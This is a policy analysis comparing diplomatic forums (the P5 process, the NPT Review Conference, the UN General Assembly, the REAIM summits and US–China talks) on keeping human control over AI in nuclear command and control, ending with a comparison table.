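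The five could build on existing agreements. A US–Soviet agreement of 1971 requires each side to notify the other at once if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, when either could create a risk of nuclear war. France and the United Kingdom made their own agreements with Moscow on accidental nuclear war in 1976 and 1977. None of these texts mentions AI, but the US–Soviet agreement could cover a false track produced by an AI system. China is party to none of them, so a P5 arrangement would add most by including China. Su and colleagues point out that Washington and Moscow agreed on a communications link for cyber activities in 2013, which is a precedent for adding a new technology to existing crisis channels.

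As the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group argues, a state can strengthen its safeguards through a fail-safe review without negotiation, a treaty or verification. The United States carried out a review in 2022. P5 officials could afterwards compare the questions their reviewers asked while keeping the answers secret. Some of these questions are in Gryazin's commentary: whether someone could corrupt the data or the output, whether responsibility is clearly assigned, and whether people can interrupt an automated process. This exchange would not prove that any system was safe, and a state could hold a superficial review and describe it well. But if one delegation mentioned a test that the others had not thought of, they could run it at home without admitting that they had needed to.

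### The record of 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says that Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about having enough weapons to face China's growing arsenal obstructed an extension. Neither problem would prevent the five from publishing a sentence about human control. But a verified agreement on software looks unlikely when the two states with the most experience of counting each other's missiles no longer have a treaty limiting them.

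The dispute over nuclear testing is a closer parallel. During negotiations on the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the five agreed that it would allow no explosive yield. The United States now accuses China of a 10-ton nuclear explosion in June 2020, and it has accused Russia of secret tests. The Arms Control Association reports that on 8 October 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a senior US arms control official, argued that the treaty's monitoring system could not verify the zero-yield standard. The five agreed on a standard but still dispute compliance, because very small explosions are hard to detect. Compliance with a definition of human control would be even harder to verify, since a change in software produces no seismic signal.

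Testing also competes with AI for the group's time. In May, France, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed that the P5 discuss confidence-building measures on monitoring tests. France, which chairs the process, had set out its agenda on 27 April. The published items are measures to reduce strategic risks, a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons, the entry into force of the test-ban treaty, and the launch of discussions on strategic stability. None names AI, though the first is broad enough to include it. Saltini's 2023 survey suggests a possible reason. Experts in France regarded the technology as too immature for nuclear doctrine, and the French debate on deterrence is traditionally conservative. French views may have changed since then.

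Officials of the five met in New York in the week of 5 October, on the fringes of the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. They did not publicise the talks, and the Arms Control Association learned of them from diplomats who spoke anonymously. The talks were meant to improve understanding of one another's doctrines and postures, so a delegate could easily have asked how AI figures in early warning, but no public account shows whether anyone did. The officials met in the same week as Yeaw's presentation, which several diplomatic observers called "confrontational", and the fact that they met at all counts in favour of the process. The secrecy may have helped them to talk frankly, but a joint statement would eventually require the five governments to speak publicly.

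The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported a newer development in December. If China, Russia and the United States begin to discuss risk reduction without France and the United Kingdom, they could take up AI there too, leaving the P5 process with less to do.

### Easier ground than arsenals?

Despite this record, Perry World House thinks there "might be greater potential" for agreements on AI in the nuclear domain than on other nuclear subjects or other uses of AI, and in November 2026 it launched a project to look for them. It answers the common objection that AI changes too fast for diplomats by arguing that what matters is how fast militaries can absorb the technology, which is slow enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years. It answers another objection, about the role of private companies, by arguing that commercial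 AI comes with partly public standards and testing practices, which negotiators can cite more easily than classified programmes.

The second reply is convincing for definitions and fail-safe reviews. Officials could discuss a published method for testing whether a model makes confident errors, and they would not have to mention any nuclear system. The first reply is more doubtful, because although nuclear forces adopt technology slowly, the analysts who brief them may not, and an updated model can behave differently from the one a review examined. An agreement about particular types of model would probably become outdated, but a rule that leaders must know when an assessment comes from AI should remain useful.

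A simpler reason to think AI could be easier than limiting arsenals is that some AI measures require little trust. To limit arsenals, a state has to give up weapons or accept fewer than it wants, and it needs to know that its rivals are doing the same. A state that reviews its own warning system is safer from its own mistakes and loses nothing if its rivals don't review theirs. Its rivals benefit too, because they are the likely targets of a mistaken launch. This reasoning does not extend to Saltini's moratorium, because a state that kept to it could fear losing an advantage to one that cheated.

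The five would still need specific measures to discuss, and experts have produced few. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends technical talks among the major nuclear-armed states on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. The association is now working with the European Leadership Network (ELN) and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab on a menu of such safeguards. The ELN's *Firebreaks*, which describes the project, concedes that specific recommendations have so far been "tentative and scattershot". The partners plan to assess their ideas in the American context before asking experts on the other nuclear-armed states whether the ideas would work there.

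## How the other forums compare

Governments have also discussed AI in nuclear command at the NPT Review Conference, in the UN General Assembly, at the REAIM summits and in talks between the United States and China. These forums differ in who takes part, how they reach decisions and how much they can keep secret. Those differences explain much of what each has produced.

### The NPT Review Conference

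The roughly 190 parties to the NPT, including the P5, meet about every five years to review the treaty. They adopt a final document by consensus, so a single delegation can block it. They give speeches in public but negotiate much of the text in private. No government would describe its warning system in front of so many others. But states without nuclear weapons can question the P5 directly, which they cannot do in the P5 process.

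The 2026 conference ran in New York from 27 April to 22 May and ended without a final document, as the previous two had. L'Orient Today reported that Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided, wrote four drafts and then decided not to present the text for adoption.

Earlier drafts contained language on AI in nuclear command and control. According to InDepthNews, only Russia opposed it, and the final draft omitted it. If that is right, China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States did not oppose the language, less than six months after all four had declined to support a General Assembly resolution on the same subject. They may have found the NPT wording easier to accept. They may also have stayed silent because they expected Russia to object, so their silence is weak evidence of agreement.

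The AI language disappeared along with a paragraph on nuclear sharing, every reference to North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, and a set of safety principles for the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. The news agency IPS (2026) also found that the final draft had weakened much of the language on the nuclear-weapon states' obligations.

AI had no visible part in the conference's failure. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that Viet acknowledged difficulties with more than one section but called the wording on Iran "a very important reason" for the impasse. Paragraph 15 of the final draft said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the magazine that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran refused to accept it, and objected that the text no longer condemned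 US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Delegations also argued about the war itself, and a bulletin by WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation, records the US delegation defending it as a way to "protect the American people".

In *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, Sethi and Samudra (2026) note that the Iran paragraph quickly became the justification for the failure, but they think geopolitics would have made this conference difficult in any case. Either way, disagreement over AI could not have blocked the final draft, which no longer mentioned AI. If the AI language had stayed in, Russia could have blocked the document over it, as it did in 2022 over passages on Zaporizhzhia.

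Unlike the other forums, the NPT still offers a schedule for reporting. A working paper for the conference, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), would have had the five report on disarmament matters to the treaty's preparatory committee in 2028 and the 2030 conference take stock. Any of the five could add a page on AI to such a report without waiting for an agreed final document, much as Saltini proposed.

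### The General Assembly

All nine nuclear-armed states sit in the UN General Assembly. It decides by majority vote, so none of them can block a resolution, but its disarmament resolutions are not binding. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on each draft before the full Assembly does. The debates and votes are public.

Mexico began consultations on AI in nuclear command in July 2025. It put forward a draft resolution that October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the United Nations. The First Committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

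The main paragraph of UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), "demands" human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution also urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to voluntarily tell other states how they carry out those policies. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing forums. Mexico stressed that the resolution creates no new body and has no budget.

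The Assembly's request is broader than either of the existing pledges because it calls for control over the systems themselves. It therefore covers a filter for missile tracks whether or not a government considers the filter critical. But the resolution defines neither control nor oversight. Switzerland voted for it but complained that it neglected the specific features of human control of nuclear weapons and included too little on follow-up, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

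The drafters also addressed the worry that had partly led to the removal of the nuclear clause from the American Political Declaration. Each of the three paragraphs applies only "pending the total elimination" of nuclear weapons. Zimbabwe explained that its vote did not endorse their use, and Egypt and New Zealand, both members of the New Agenda Coalition, voted in favour. States that favour disarmament will evidently accept a principle of human control if the text makes clear that they still want nuclear weapons eliminated.

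### Why the five did not vote for it

In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), also delivered for the United Kingdom and the United States, the three governments objected that the resolution did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They then repeated their 2022 promise almost word for word. This was significant for the United States because the Trump administration was standing by a commitment made under Biden.

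The objection is rather weak. The preamble mentions benefits, though in uses such as verifying disarmament, not in better warning of an attack. Japan and India also wanted more balance, but they only abstained. The scope of the demand is more likely to be the difficulty, since a military that uses software throughout its warning network would have to explain how people oversee all of it. Two researchers at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, suggest that the nuclear-weapon states opposed the text because even a non-binding resolution can create expectations about their behaviour.

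Before the vote, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate called the initiative premature because states share no definition of AI or of human control. The delegate said any declaration made without one would be speculative. Russia also considered it counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear systems from the wider question of strategic stability, and it wanted discussions mainly among the states that have nuclear weapons.

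This is a clearer official position than the interview with Karakaev gave. Russia has now said on the record that nuclear-armed states are the right ones to discuss the subject, so rejecting a P5 discussion as the wrong format would be awkward. Russia could still insist on agreeing the definitions first, which might take as long as the glossary did. It could also tie AI to missile defence or other parts of strategic stability on which the five have disagreed for years.

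China's reasons are harder to establish. The RSIS researchers say China's reasons resembled those of the other nuclear-weapon states, but they don't quote a Chinese statement. The resolution mentions the Biden–Xi sentence and urges other states to make similar declarations, and China probably had little objection to that part. Abstaining let China withhold support from a demand that extends to early warning while not voting against the majority in a body whose central role it defends.

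The vote also brought out the views of India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but no seat in the P5 process. India told the committee that humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons. But it also said that AI might improve nuclear command and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. According to RSIS, Pakistan objected that the text ignored risks beyond command and control and overlooked differences between nuclear-armed states.

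### Military AI more broadly

In the same session the Assembly adopted a second resolution, on military AI in general, by 167 votes to 5. Russia and the United States voted against it, but China, France and the United Kingdom did not. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that this time it warned of "a global governance regime" that would centralise control over the technology. Washington objected here to the UN taking on the subject at all, so a better-balanced paragraph about benefits would not have resolved its objection.

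That resolution led to a three-day exchange in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes it as the first gathering of its kind under UN auspices. States exchanged views but did not negotiate. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs was to send a factual summary to the First Committee that autumn.

Resolution 80/23 had also placed nuclear command on the provisional agenda for the First Committee's autumn 2026 session. It is unclear whether the committee took the subject any further. On the separate question of autonomous weapons, Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a large majority. A majority is easy to assemble on these subjects, but getting the states that own the weapons to join it is much harder. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes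 rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as the main limits of Resolution 80/23.

American officials have little patience with this sort of diplomacy. Explaining its votes in November 2025, the United States said that the obstacle to disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements" but the failure of China and Russia to engage. That is partly true, and it also suggests that Washington is unlikely to put much effort into a P5 joint statement.

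### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea launched the REAIM summits in The Hague in 2023. The summits bring together governments, companies and researchers. Their texts are not binding, and each government chooses whether to endorse them. A reluctant state therefore cannot block a text, but it also faces no consequences for staying away. The meetings are too open for anyone to discuss a classified system.

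At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about sixty states endorsed a Blueprint for Action. Its nuclear passage adopts the promise in the 2022 working paper, so it covers the decision on nuclear use and the critical steps before and after it. The Blueprint adds that this is without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, a qualification much like the one Mexico used a year later.

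France, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed the Blueprint. China attended but did not endorse it, although it had backed the shorter call to action from The Hague. Russia has endorsed none of the REAIM texts. The Blueprint thus spread the Western wording to dozens of states without nuclear weapons but won it no new support among the five.

The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, attracted less support. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, including France and the United Kingdom, and that China and the United States opted out. The declaration affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command. By opting out, the United States did not withdraw its nuclear pledge, which it had repeated at the UN three months earlier. But REAIM can no longer count on support from the United States,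 which did the most to promote the pledge's wording.

SIPRI's advice to begin in looser settings such as REAIM made more sense when the United States was still signing the summit texts. The summits remain a good place to work out questions such as what an officer needs to know about an AI assessment, because engineers and officers from smaller militaries attend, but someone would then have to take the answers to Russia and China.

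### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their technology sector. But six months later in Lima, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and each government included this in its own written summary.

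The next round was again between the presidents. After their summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents (Axios 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). If the channel extends to military systems, either government could use it to tell the other that an alert followed a technical fault. A channel for civilian accidents or cyberattacks would be much less useful in a nuclear crisis, unless officials had agreed beforehand that they could use it for one.

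Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Most of what is known about the result comes from what officials said afterwards. Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that they should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026).

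Bessent's version would be wider than the Lima sentence because it also covers conventional weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control", since an officer who only glances at a screen is involved. China's phrase uses "control" but applies to AI in general and does not mention nuclear weapons. The 2024 Lima sentence is still the firmest statement on nuclear use that the two governments have put in writing.

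### Should two states go first?

There is a good practical case for talks between Washington and Beijing alone. Two governments can agree on a text faster than five, and American and Chinese companies build most of the world's strongest AI models. There is also precedent, since Washington, Paris and London each reached their own agreement with Moscow on accidental nuclear war without having to persuade all the nuclear-armed states at once. China has no such agreement, so a working channel with Washington would fill the largest gap.

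The drawback of a US–China channel is that it leaves out Russia, which has one of the two largest arsenals and keeps the option to launch on warning. The channel would not reduce the risk that a Russian radar operator trusts a faulty classification. It also would not help India and Pakistan, whose missiles have far less distance to cover. Russia has argued that such matters belong among the nuclear-armed states, so it might also refuse a text written by only two of them.

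On balance, China and the United States should go ahead with an incident channel, because waiting for Russia would gain nothing. Agreeing on a definition of human control without the other nuclear-weapon states is riskier. If the two settled on a narrow definition, the others could adopt it as the most that anyone may ask of them, and it would not cover the steps before the decision to use nuclear weapons. The planned discussions among China, Russia and the United States could include Russia sooner, but they would leave out France and the United Kingdom.

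| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Room for secrecy | Result on AI and nuclear weapons | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5 process | The five | Consensus | High | No joint text | Include the other four nuclear-armed states, or show outsiders much |
| NPT Review Conference | About 190 parties, including the five | Consensus | Low, apart from closed drafting | AI language in early drafts, none in the final one | Get past a Russian objection |
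| General Assembly | All UN members, including all nine nuclear-armed states | Majority vote | Very low | Resolution 80/23, without a nuclear-armed state in favour | Bind the states it addresses |
| REAIM summits | Invited governments, companies and researchers | Each state chooses whether to endorse | Low | Nuclear passage in the 2024 Blueprint | Reach Russia, or at present keep the United States |
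| US–China talks | Two governments | Agreement between the two | High | The 2024 sentence in writing, and wider oral accounts in 2026 | Reduce the risk of a Russian false alarm |
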